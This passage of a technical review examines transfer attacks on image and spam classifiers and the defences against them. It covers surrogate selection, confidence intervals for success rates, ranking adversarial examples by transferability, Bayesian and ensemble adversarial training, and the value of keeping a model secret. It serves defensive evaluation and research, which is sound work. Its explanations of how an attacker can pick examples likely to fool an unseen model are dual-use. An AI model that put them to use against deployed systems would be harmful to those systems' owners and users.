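1. State the attacker's knowledge, data, feedback and number of attempts, along with the attack algorithm and the perturbation budget.
2. Draw a set of surrogates from the attacker's belief, including defended models as often as she would expect to need them.
3. Compute perturbations on the surrogates and check that they fool those surrogates. If they don't, the attack is too weak or the code has a fault.
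4. Apply the perturbations to the system itself or to held-out targets. The tester should fix all settings beforehand, because tuning them on the results would give the simulated attacker feedback that she isn't supposed to have.
5. Repeat with new surrogate sets, and report the success rate for every combination of surrogate set and target as well as the mean.

Testing the deployed system itself avoids guessing which models resemble it. It also captures the effect of any resizing or compression applied to images before they reach the model, which a test on the model alone would miss. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) shows that laboratory findings don't always carry over to commercial vision services. It found that no architecture consistently worked best as a surrogate against these services, and that attack success correlated much more strongly with the $L_2$ size of a perturbation than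 with its $L_\infty$ size.

### How precise the estimate is

Suppose a researcher attacks eight held-out targets with 500 inputs each and measures success rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean is 0.60. Treating the test as 4,000 independent attacks understates the uncertainty in this estimate because it ignores the variation between targets. It gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/4000} \approx 0.008$ and a 95% interval of 0.60 plus or minus 0.015.

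This interval is much too narrow if the researcher wants the average rate for the population from which the targets came. Attacks on the same target share its weaknesses, so they aren't independent. The independent units are the eight models. Their rates have a standard deviation of 0.25, so the standard error of the mean is $0.25/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.089$. With eight units, the 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors to each side (from the $t$ distribution with seven degrees of freedom), which gives

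$$0.60 \pm 2.36 \times 0.089 \approx 0.39 \text{ to } 0.81$$

The 4,000 attacks are worth only about 31 independent ones.

Testing more inputs per target would barely reduce the margin of error. With 500 inputs, chance accounts for less than 1% of the variance between the eight measured rates, and the rest comes from real differences between the models. Doubling the number of targets to 16 would reduce the margin from 0.21 to 0.13, if the spread of the rates stayed the same. A margin of 0.05 would take about 100 targets, and more if many of them are closely related.

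The interval describes the average rate over many targets, and the rate for one further target is far less certain. If that target comes from the same population, its rate has a 7 in 9 chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the eight rates, here 0.2 and 0.9. An owner who has only an attack's published results on other models therefore learns little about how well it would work on their own.

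The calculation also ignores the choice of surrogates. When Katzir and Elovici attacked CIFAR-10 networks from two surrogates that differed only in their random starting parameters, about 20% of the outcomes differed. With $n_S$ independent surrogate sets and $n_T$ targets, the variance of the mean is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{n_S} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n_T}$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_T$ are the standard deviations between surrogate sets and between targets. If $\sigma_S$ is 0.1 and the researcher used one surrogate set, the standard error rises from 0.089 to 0.134. With five sets it is 0.099. An owner who tests one particular model can drop the second term, since that model isn't a sample from anything. The precision then depends mainly on the number of surrogate sets.

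### Choosing surrogates by similarity

A company can't test every surrogate that an attacker might train. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes choosing a few by how similar they are to the target. Very similar surrogates should share many of the target's weaknesses, while dissimilar ones may reveal weaknesses that the others don't.

They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same images. For one layer of the first network, the tester computes a table $K$ whose entry $K_{ij}$ measures how alike the layer's activations are for images $i$ and $j$. A table $L$ does the same for a layer of the second network. After centring both tables, so that every row and column averages zero, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

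$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} \tilde K_{ij}\, \tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} \tilde K_{ij}^2}\; \sqrt{\sum_{ij} \tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score is near 1 if the same images have activations close to each other in both layers, even if the layers have different numbers of units. Averaging the score over pairs of layers gives a score for the two networks.

Cox and Bunzel recommend using at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more. At least one should have a score of about 0.55 or higher with the target, and at least one a score of about 0.35 or lower. They suggest then using a regression to estimate risk from the results. They report no experiments of their own, so they haven't tested whether surrogates chosen this way work better than random ones, or whether the risk estimate is accurate. They present the thresholds as a starting point that users should adapt.

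The thresholds and the regression come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 convolutional networks. The scores averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and ranged from 0.32 to 0.57. The recommended thresholds are therefore two standard deviations from the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about four of the 190 pairs pass each threshold, so most of the networks would have no sufficiently similar partner among the other 19. Klause and Bunzel also tried a variant that compares only layers at similar depths, which gave higher scores, from 0.40 to 0.75.

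They then trained a decision tree to predict the success rate of a transferred attack from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. They kept 20% of the data for testing. The table shows how often the prediction was within one percentage point of the measured rate, and how the tree's mean squared error compared with the error from always predicting the average. "Black-box" here means attacks that use only a network's outputs. They ran these attacks on one network and transferred them to another. The C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it.

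| Attacks | Within one point | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, targeted | 96% | 99% lower |
| Black-box, untargeted | 74% | 95% lower |
| C&W, targeted | 91% | 98% lower |
| C&W, untargeted | 71% | 94% lower |
| All white-box, targeted | 3% | 15% higher |
| All white-box, untargeted | 4% | 34% higher |

The tree worked for attacks whose success rates varied little between networks, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. It did worse than the plain average for the two gradient attacks whose rates varied most, which are the attacks for which an owner would most need a prediction.

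The good results may not depend on similarity at all. The random split did not keep any network out of training, so each test network probably also appeared in training pairs. The number of layers nearly identifies a network, so the tree could have used it to memorise which networks are easy to fool. Klause and Bunzel found no visible relationship between similarity and success in these cases. A fairer test would hold out whole networks, since a newly designed model would not appear in the training data.

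The measured rates are also puzzling. C&W and black-box attacks transferred with 92% to 94% success, although direct attacks averaged only 87%, and targeted attacks with projected gradient descent transferred better than untargeted ones (75% against 46%). Other studies find that targeted attacks transfer worse, and *Transfer Attacks Revisited* ranks C&W below both gradient attacks for transferability. The figures would fit the usual pattern if they were the share of attacked images that the target still classified correctly. This is only a guess, since the paper reports them as success rates, but until someone checks them they are a weak basis for a risk estimate.

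*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) provides better evidence that similarity matters. In separate regressions for each target and budget, attack success correlated strongly with the surrogate's smoothness and with its similarity to the target. Selecting surrogates by similarity may therefore be a reasonable way to search for a model's weaknesses.

Averaging over such a selection can misestimate an attacker's success rate, because it gives extreme surrogates more weight than she would. Suppose attacks succeed on 70% of inputs with similar surrogates and on 10% with dissimilar ones. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average of 40%. But an attacker who has only a 10% chance of picking a similar surrogate, and otherwise picks a dissimilar one, has an expected success rate of $0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 16\%$. To estimate her success, the owner has to weight each group by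 how likely she is to pick from it, given her beliefs. The 70% is still worth reporting, because it shows what she could achieve with a lucky or well-informed choice.

### Can an attacker predict whether one example will transfer?

Katzir and Elovici object to judging transfer attacks by their success rate. A spy or someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport may have only one attempt, and even an 80% chance of success may be too low. They argue that nobody can predict whether a particular adversarial example will fool a particular target without knowing the target's parameters, and conclude that transfer attacks pose little threat to real systems.

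They tested this under conditions that favour the attacker, who knew the target's architecture, training data and training method. They used one network to compute 100 adversarial examples for each of 1,000 MNIST images, then tried all of them on 100 networks that differed only in their random initialisation. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the average example fooled 36% of the targets. Very few images in either test produced examples that fooled nearly every target.

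These results show that the attacker can't be certain, but it doesn't follow that she can't predict anything. Call the share of the 100 targets that an example fools its transfer rate. On MNIST the transfer rates had a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.18. The outcome of a single attempt has a variance of $0.08 \times 0.92 = 0.074$, and differences between the examples' transfer rates account for $0.18^2 = 0.032$ of it, or 44%. An attacker who knew the transfer rates could choose examples far more likely to work than the average one. She could estimate them by training more networks with the same recipe and counting how many each example fools, which is what Katzir and Elovici did themselves. (On CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives 88%, but this is hard to reconcile with their statement that near-perfect transfer was extremely rare.)

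They also compared examples made on two surrogates with different random starts. The outcomes agreed in only 27% of cases, excluding examples that fooled no target. But each comparison was between two different perturbations, one from each surrogate. The result therefore shows that it matters which surrogate an attacker uses to compute a perturbation. The comparison did not test whether she could use further models to predict how that perturbation will do.

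The attack they used places each example very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so a slightly different boundary in the target is enough to make the example fail. Attackers who want their examples to transfer use the whole perturbation budget. In the MNIST tests by Gubri and colleagues, a full-budget attack on a single network with the target's architecture fooled the target on more than half of the images.

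Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, take up the attacker's side of the problem. They rank adversarial examples by the attacker's probability of success over the models she considers possible, which they call expected transferability. The attacker computes examples on one surrogate and estimates this probability with others. Counting how many she fools would leave many ties, so they average the models' confidence instead:

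$$\text{score}(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(1 - \hat p_j(y \mid x')\big)$$

This is one minus the average probability of the correct label. Earlier attacks minimised that average to create a perturbation, but here the attacker uses it to choose among perturbations she already has.

The tests of the ranking used three extra surrogates. The target and surrogates all had different architectures, except in some cases where the attacker had another size of the target's architecture. In one ImageNet test with a budget of 4/255, examples computed on a ResNet-18 fooled a Swin transformer 19.6% of the time. The rate was 95.1% among the 5% of examples with the highest scores and 74.8% among the top 20%. The highest possible rate for the top 20% was 98.1%, because fewer than 20% of all the examples fooled the target.

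The ranking was less reliable on a small collection of road signs. Adversarial examples made on a ResNet-18 fooled a vision transformer only 1.3% of the time. Among the top-ranked 5% of examples, the rate was 15.8%, while a perfect ranking would have reached 26.3%. Levy and colleagues suspect that models trained on so few images have less in common.

Most of the benefit comes from being free to choose the image. A malware author can pick whichever program is easiest to disguise, but the person at the airport has to use their own face. To test the airport case, Levy and colleagues computed 27 perturbations of each image and kept the one with the highest score. They describe the improvement as modest in many settings, although their conclusion calls the method remarkably effective for a single specific sample. Their tables for this experiment report success rates of up to 100%, but only after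 also selecting the best images, and the top 5% of 100 images is only five images. Choosing among perturbations helps less because transfer rates vary little between perturbations of the same image. On MNIST, Katzir and Elovici measured an average standard deviation of 0.02 for perturbations of one image, compared with 0.18 over all images and perturbations.

So both papers can be right about their own attacker. If an attacker gains $G$ by succeeding and loses $C$ by failing, an attack is worthwhile when its probability of success exceeds $C/(G+C)$. An attacker who would lose 19 times as much by failing as she would gain by succeeding needs a probability above 95%, which she might reach if she can choose the image but seldom otherwise. One who loses nothing by failing can attack at any probability, and the model's owner can't assume that every attacker needs a high probability of success.

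The owner needs to estimate the attack's overall success rate, which can be easier to predict than whether a particular example will work. Suppose each example has a 60% chance of fooling a given target, independently of the others. The result for any one example is uncertain, but the success rate over 10,000 of them will very likely be between 59% and 61%. Levy and colleagues recommend that owners also measure the success rate among the $k$ examples that an attacker would rank highest, which they call transferability at $k$, because the average over all examples doesn't show how often an attacker who uses only those examples would succeed.

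An attacker who relies on the ranking needs such a rate too, because the score only puts examples in order. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of success. To estimate how often her best examples work, she has to hold out some of her own models and attack them as if they were the target. Like the estimate from the eight targets, hers is limited by how many different models she tried and by how closely they resemble the real target.

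## Training a defence against an attacker with incomplete knowledge

An owner (the "defender" in this literature) who can simulate uninformed attackers can also train the model on their attacks. The defender then has to deal with the attacker's uncertainty about the model, and with the defender's own uncertainty about what the attacker wants, what she believes about the model and how she computes her attack.

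The two enter the calculation at different points. Let $b(m)$ be the attacker's belief that the target is model $m$, and let $u(x', m)$ be what she gains from sending $x'$ to it. She chooses

$$a(x;\, u, b) = \arg\max_{x'} \sum_m b(m)\, u(x', m)$$

The defender doesn't know $u$ and $b$, so he puts a distribution over them. This gives a distribution over attacks, $p(x' \mid x)$, the probability that the attacker turns $x$ into $x'$. The attacker averages over her own uncertainty inside the maximisation, and the defender averages over $u$ and $b$ outside it.

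The example with three linear classifiers shows why the order matters. An attacker who assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to classifiers A, B and C always takes the diagonal step, which fools both A and B. Suppose that for each simulated attack, the defender instead draws a classifier with these probabilities and tells the attacker which one it is. The simulated attackers then move $x_1$ down 50% of the time, $x_2$ down 30% of the time and $x_1$ up 20% of the time. None of them has a reason to take the diagonal step, so the defender could train on thousands of simulated attacks without seeing the one that the uncertain attacker would use.

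### The objection to common knowledge

Gallego Alcalá traces the field back to a 2004 model of spam filtering by Dalvi and colleagues. The defender trains a filter on unaltered messages. The spammer knows everything about the filter and finds the cheapest change that gets each message through. The defender also knows everything about the spammer, and so can work out which original messages the spammer would have changed into the one that arrived.

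Game theorists call a fact common knowledge if all players know it, know that the others know it, and so on. Dalvi and colleagues themselves stressed that common knowledge is a strong assumption. Opponents in security have good reason to hide their costs and beliefs, but Gallego Alcalá finds that later game-theoretic defences mostly kept the assumption.

One can relax the assumption and still use game theory. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) uses a Bayesian game in which the defender is unsure of the attacker's payoff, and derives the classifiers a defender should use at equilibrium. But the players in a Bayesian game usually still share a prior over the possible payoffs.

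In adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua and colleagues favour, the defender treats the attacker's choice as a random event instead of solving for an equilibrium. The defender estimates the probabilities of each choice by modelling the attacker's decision problem. The two do not need a common prior, but the defender still has to supply one, and the defence can fail if that prior is badly wrong.

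### Simulating the attacker's decision

*Adversarial classification* (2018) applied this idea to classifiers. Under common knowledge, the probability that a given original would become the observed message is either 0 or 1, but without that assumption it can be anything in between. *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024) develops the approach further, and Gallego Alcalá's thesis sets out a version of the calculation in detail.

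Suppose the attacker has a malicious input $x$ and could send any altered version $z$. Let $P(z)$ be her probability that the classifier will flag $z$. Her expected utility is

$$P(z)\, u_{\text{caught}} + \big(1 - P(z)\big)\, u_{\text{missed}}$$

The defender knows neither the utilities nor $P$, and simulates her choice as follows:

1. Draw the utilities and the probabilities $P(z)$ from distributions that express the defender's beliefs about the attacker.
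2. Find the version $z$ with the highest expected utility for this draw.
3. Repeat this $K$ times. The share of runs in which $x$ becomes $x'$ is the estimate of $p(x' \mid x)$.

Gallego Alcalá sets the two utilities to 0 and 1 and assumes that altering an input doesn't reduce the attacker's utility. Any attacker who prefers a miss then sends the version she thinks the classifier is least likely to flag, so only her beliefs vary. Her utilities would matter if alterations reduced them, for instance if a spammer had to delete part of the sales pitch.

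He suggests drawing the attacker's beliefs, $P(z)$, from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. Its mean is the probability the defender would assign to $z$ being malicious, and its variance depends on how much the defender knows about the attacker. With zero variance, the simulated attacker knows the defender's probabilities exactly. Using this distribution also stops a regress in which the attacker's beliefs should depend on what she thinks the defender expects of her, and so on.

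Centring the distribution on the defender's own probabilities makes the simulated attacker's estimates right on average. Real transfer attackers are often systematically wrong, for example because all their surrogate models belong to the wrong family. To simulate them, a defender could take $P(z)$ from surrogate models instead.

Once the defender has the attack probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an observed message is spam:

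$$p(\text{spam} \mid x') \propto p(\text{spam}) \sum_x p(x' \mid x)\, p(x \mid \text{spam})$$

Suppose 40% of all messages are spam. The message $x'$ makes up 1% of legitimate mail and 0.1% of unaltered spam, so a filter that ignores attackers gives it a 6% probability of being spam. Another message, $x_1$, makes up 5% of spam, and in 30% of the simulations the spammer disguises it as $x'$. If spam that already looks like $x'$ is left unchanged, the share of spam arriving as $x'$ is $0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.001 = 1.6\%$, and the probability that $x'$ is spam rises to 52%. A defender who was certain that the spammer would disguise $x_1$ as some other message would have kept the estimate at 6% and let $x'$ through.

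The sum is over every original that could have become $x'$. Gallego Alcalá's spam data record whether each of 54 words is present in a message. If the attacker can change any number of these entries, there are $2^{54}$ possible originals, or about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$. Gallego and colleagues avoid the full sum with approximate Bayesian computation. Its basic form is to draw possible originals, simulate an attack on each, and keep those whose attacked version is close to the observed input. For images, such matches are too rare for the method to be practical.

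### Moving the simulation into training

For large models, Gallego and colleagues simulate the attacker during training instead. The version in the thesis works for any classifier whose output probabilities are differentiable in its parameters $\theta$. To represent the defender's uncertainty about the attack, the defender adds noise to the iterated gradient attack:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x_t, \theta) + \mathcal{N}(0, 2\epsilon)$$

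The defender can also draw the step size and the number of steps at random, or toss a coin between two attack algorithms.

The defender represents the attacker's uncertainty about the model by replacing the single network with several parameter settings, drawn by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the sampler on which cSGLD builds. Each training step updates these settings on equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, and the finished classifier averages the predictions from all the settings. Gallego Alcalá assumes that the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the parameters, but the method varies only the parameters.

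This only loosely represents an uninformed attacker, because each noisy attack follows the gradient of one parameter setting, while a hedging attacker would follow the average gradient over many settings. If each network also trains on attacks computed on itself, the procedure is close to ordinary adversarial training with added noise.

The noise may also be too strong. Taken literally, with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula moves each pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction at each step and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. Even if the gradient never changed sign, the attack would need 200 steps before the steady movement matched the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. With fewer steps, the defender would be training mostly on random noise.

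### Spam and digits

The spam experiments used 4,601 emails. Simple word changes cut the accuracy of four undefended classifiers from 89–95% to 66–77%. Gallego Alcalá then retrained two of them, a logistic regression and a neural network, and averaged five parameter samples for each prediction. The noisy attack formula doesn't suit words, so this test included only the attacker's uncertainty about the parameters.

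The two classifiers were 93.1% and 93.7% accurate on clean mail without the defence, and 94.6% and 96.0% accurate on attacked mail with it. Gallego Alcalá suggests that training against an adversary acts as a regulariser, which keeps the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Alternatively, the attack may have made spam easier to recognise, because only spam is altered in this setting and the classifier can learn to detect traces of the alterations. A spammer who could see the new classifier would avoid leaving those traces.

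The image experiments used MNIST and compared no defence, ordinary adversarial training, and the new method with both kinds of uncertainty. Without a defence, accuracy fell to around 50% under the single-step attack. The new method was more accurate than adversarial training under both single-step and iterated attacks, especially when the attacks were strong. The test changed both uncertainties at once, so it can't show which of them helped. Part of the gain could also come from averaging several networks.

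### One framework for training and run time

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) extends the approach from classification to prediction in general. It represents the attack as a channel, $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$, a distribution over what the attacker turns $x$ into when the model has parameters $\theta$. The defender can use the channel during training or after deployment.

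In the training-time defence, the model learns as if each label came from an attacked version of the input:

$$p(y \mid x, \theta) = \int p(y \mid x', \theta)\, p(x' \mid x, \theta)\, dx'$$

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with a single attack, known with certainty, and one parameter setting. The logarithm of this integral is hard to optimise, so Arce and colleagues maximise the average log-probability instead, which is never larger. This objective penalises the model more for failing badly against one of the attacks. If the model gives the correct label probability 0.9 under one attack and 0.1 under another that is equally likely, the logarithm of the average is $-0.69$, but the average of the logarithms is $-1.20$.

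The run-time defence leaves training alone and tries to infer the original input from the altered one. In the simple form that Arce and colleagues tested, every training example is a candidate for the original. Under one sampled parameter setting $\theta_s$, the prediction is a weighted average over these examples:

$$\sum_i v_i\, p(y \mid x_i, \theta_s), \qquad v_i \propto p(x' \mid x_i, \theta_s)$$

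The weights $v_i$ add up to one and are largest for the examples from which the attack would most plausibly have produced $x'$. One version of the defence averages the predictions equally over all sampled settings, and another gives more weight to the settings that best explain $x'$. Both versions need the whole training set for every prediction. They also need a formula for the channel's probabilities, which is rarely available for iterated attacks.

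The table shows accuracy on MNIST with an $L_2$ budget of 2. All the models are Bayesian neural networks. The four training-time defences used equal parts clean and attacked images, except the mixture, which used several types of attack.

| Defence | Clean images | Single-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Adversarial training, single-step | 87% | 44% | 14% |
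| The same with random noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Mixture of attack types | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Attacks from a trained network | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Run time, equal parameter weights | 87% | 80% | 77% |
| Run time, updated parameter weights | 89% | 83% | 81% |

Random noise raised accuracy under the 50-step attack from 14% to 67%, and Arce and colleagues take this as evidence that modelling uncertainty about the attack helps. But the baseline is weak, because a network trained only on single-step attacks can learn to make its gradient misleading at the starting point, which defeats those attacks and little else. Noise may have raised accuracy only by preventing this. Separating the two explanations would require a baseline trained on iterated attacks without noise.

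The results for regression were similar. On the wine data, the 50-step attack raised the undefended model's typical error from 0.75 to 15.19. The error under attack was 6.46 with adversarial training, 1.09 with the mixture and 0.90 with the trained attack network. The run-time defences were also accurate under attack, at 1.11 and 1.15, but their errors on clean data were about as large.

The framework as tested covers only the defender's uncertainty about the attack. The channel depends on $\theta$, the parameters of the model under attack. Arce and colleagues say this dependence reflects an adversary who may have access to the system. They vary the parameters because the defender's model is Bayesian, but each simulated attack still depends on the parameters of the model it targets. To model an attacker who doesn't know the parameters, the defender would have to compute attacks on surrogates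 drawn independently of $\theta$. The mathematics allows such a channel, but the experiments don't include one.

### Training on attacks from other models

Tramèr and colleagues used independent surrogates in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2018). They had noticed that networks trained on single-step attacks computed from their own gradients learned to weaken those attacks instead of resisting them. They therefore added perturbations computed on other networks, which were trained beforehand and then frozen. The network in training can't affect a frozen network's gradients, so it can't weaken these attacks.

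This is closer to simulating an attacker who guesses at the architecture than to sampling from the defended model's own posterior. The frozen networks are her candidate models, but they aren't weighted by how likely she is to use each one. The method made ImageNet models considerably more robust to the black-box attacks of the time. Tramèr and colleagues later acknowledged that more elaborate transfer attacks had substantially reduced their models' accuracy, so the defender's distribution over attackers can be misspecified too.

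Sitawarin and colleagues (2024), in *PubDef*, assume more specifically that the attacker uses publicly available models as surrogates. They train the defended model on attacks transferred from a few of these, and they tested it with 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms. On ImageNet, it was 62% accurate under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. On clean images its accuracy was 78%, only two points below that of an undefended model.

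### What if the attacker knows more?

All these defences may fail if the attacker knows more than the defender expects. A model trained to resist attacks built on public surrogates may have little protection against someone who steals its parameters or approximates them through queries. Worst-case training, by contrast, makes no assumption about what the attacker knows.

The usual objection to worst-case training is that it lowers accuracy for all users, including those who never attack. In the collection assembled by Fenaux and colleagues, defended CIFAR-10 models classified 87.7% of clean images correctly on average, compared with 94.0% for undefended ones. On ImageNet, the averages were 71.7% and 75.8%. The defended and undefended groups contain different models, so training may not account for the whole gap.

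How much this matters depends on how common attacks are. Take VNI-FGSM, a refinement of the momentum attack, and suppose the attacker uses a defended surrogate for a defended CIFAR-10 target and an ordinary one otherwise. The average error rate under attack is then 29.5% for defended models and 85.6% for undefended ones. If a share $q$ of all inputs is attacked, a defended model makes fewer mistakes overall when

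$$56.1\,q > 6.3\,(1-q), \qquad \text{that is,} \quad q > 0.10$$

On ImageNet the threshold is 16%. Few services can expect that many attacks. But mistakes caused by an attacker may do more harm than ordinary ones. If each is ten times as bad, the CIFAR-10 threshold falls to about 1%.

One can weigh the objection itself in a similar way, using the ImageNet results of Sitawarin and colleagues. Suppose a fraction $\lambda$ of attackers know the defended model fully, and assume pessimistically that their specialised defence never withstands such an attacker. Its accuracy under attack is then $62(1-\lambda)$ percent. The adversarially trained model can't do better than 36% against informed attackers either, since they could use the same transfer attack. The specialised defence therefore wins whenever

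$$62\,(1-\lambda) > 36, \qquad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda < 0.42$$

On these figures, the defender needs to keep the model secret from most attackers, but not all. Relying on partial secrecy is a poor choice if a single successful attack would be a disaster, or if one leak would give every attacker the parameters.

### What secrecy is worth

Fenaux and colleagues use game theory to measure the value of keeping secret whether a model is defended. The attacker chooses an ordinary or a defended surrogate, and the defender chooses an ordinary or a defended target. The two sides effectively choose at the same time unless the defender discloses its choice, in which case the attacker chooses second. The table gives the target's average error rate on ImageNet under the VNI-FGSM attack.

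| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to disclose the choice should use a defended model, and the attacker then achieves 36.41%. With secrecy, the defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an ordinary model. Let $d$ be the probability of doing so. At equilibrium, the attacker's two options have to be equally good:

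$$58.16\,d + 30.01\,(1-d) = 34.84\,d + 36.41\,(1-d)$$

This gives $d = 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy is worth 0.34 percentage points. Across nine attacks and two data sets, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and did not help in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy was worth 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

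Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security, and suggest that secrecy might be more valuable when there are more defences to choose from. But their transparent defender has to commit to one kind of model. In a zero-sum game like this one, a defender that picked its defence at random could publish the probabilities without giving attackers an advantage, as long as it kept the outcome of each draw secret.

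The equilibrium figures also hold only if the attacker reasons correctly about the defender, an assumption that adversarial risk analysis rejects. Given the payoffs in the table, an attacker prefers an ordinary surrogate unless she puts the probability that the target is defended above 0.78. If most deployed models are undefended and she knows nothing else about this one, she will choose the ordinary surrogate. A defended model whose defence is secret then has an error rate of 30.01% instead of 36.41%, a reduction of 6.4 points. On CIFAR-10, with the same attack, the reduction is 13.8 points.

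Keeping the parameters secret can matter even more. When Wang and colleagues tested adversarially trained classifiers, an attacker who already knew how the target was trained could gain about 24 points by also obtaining its parameters.
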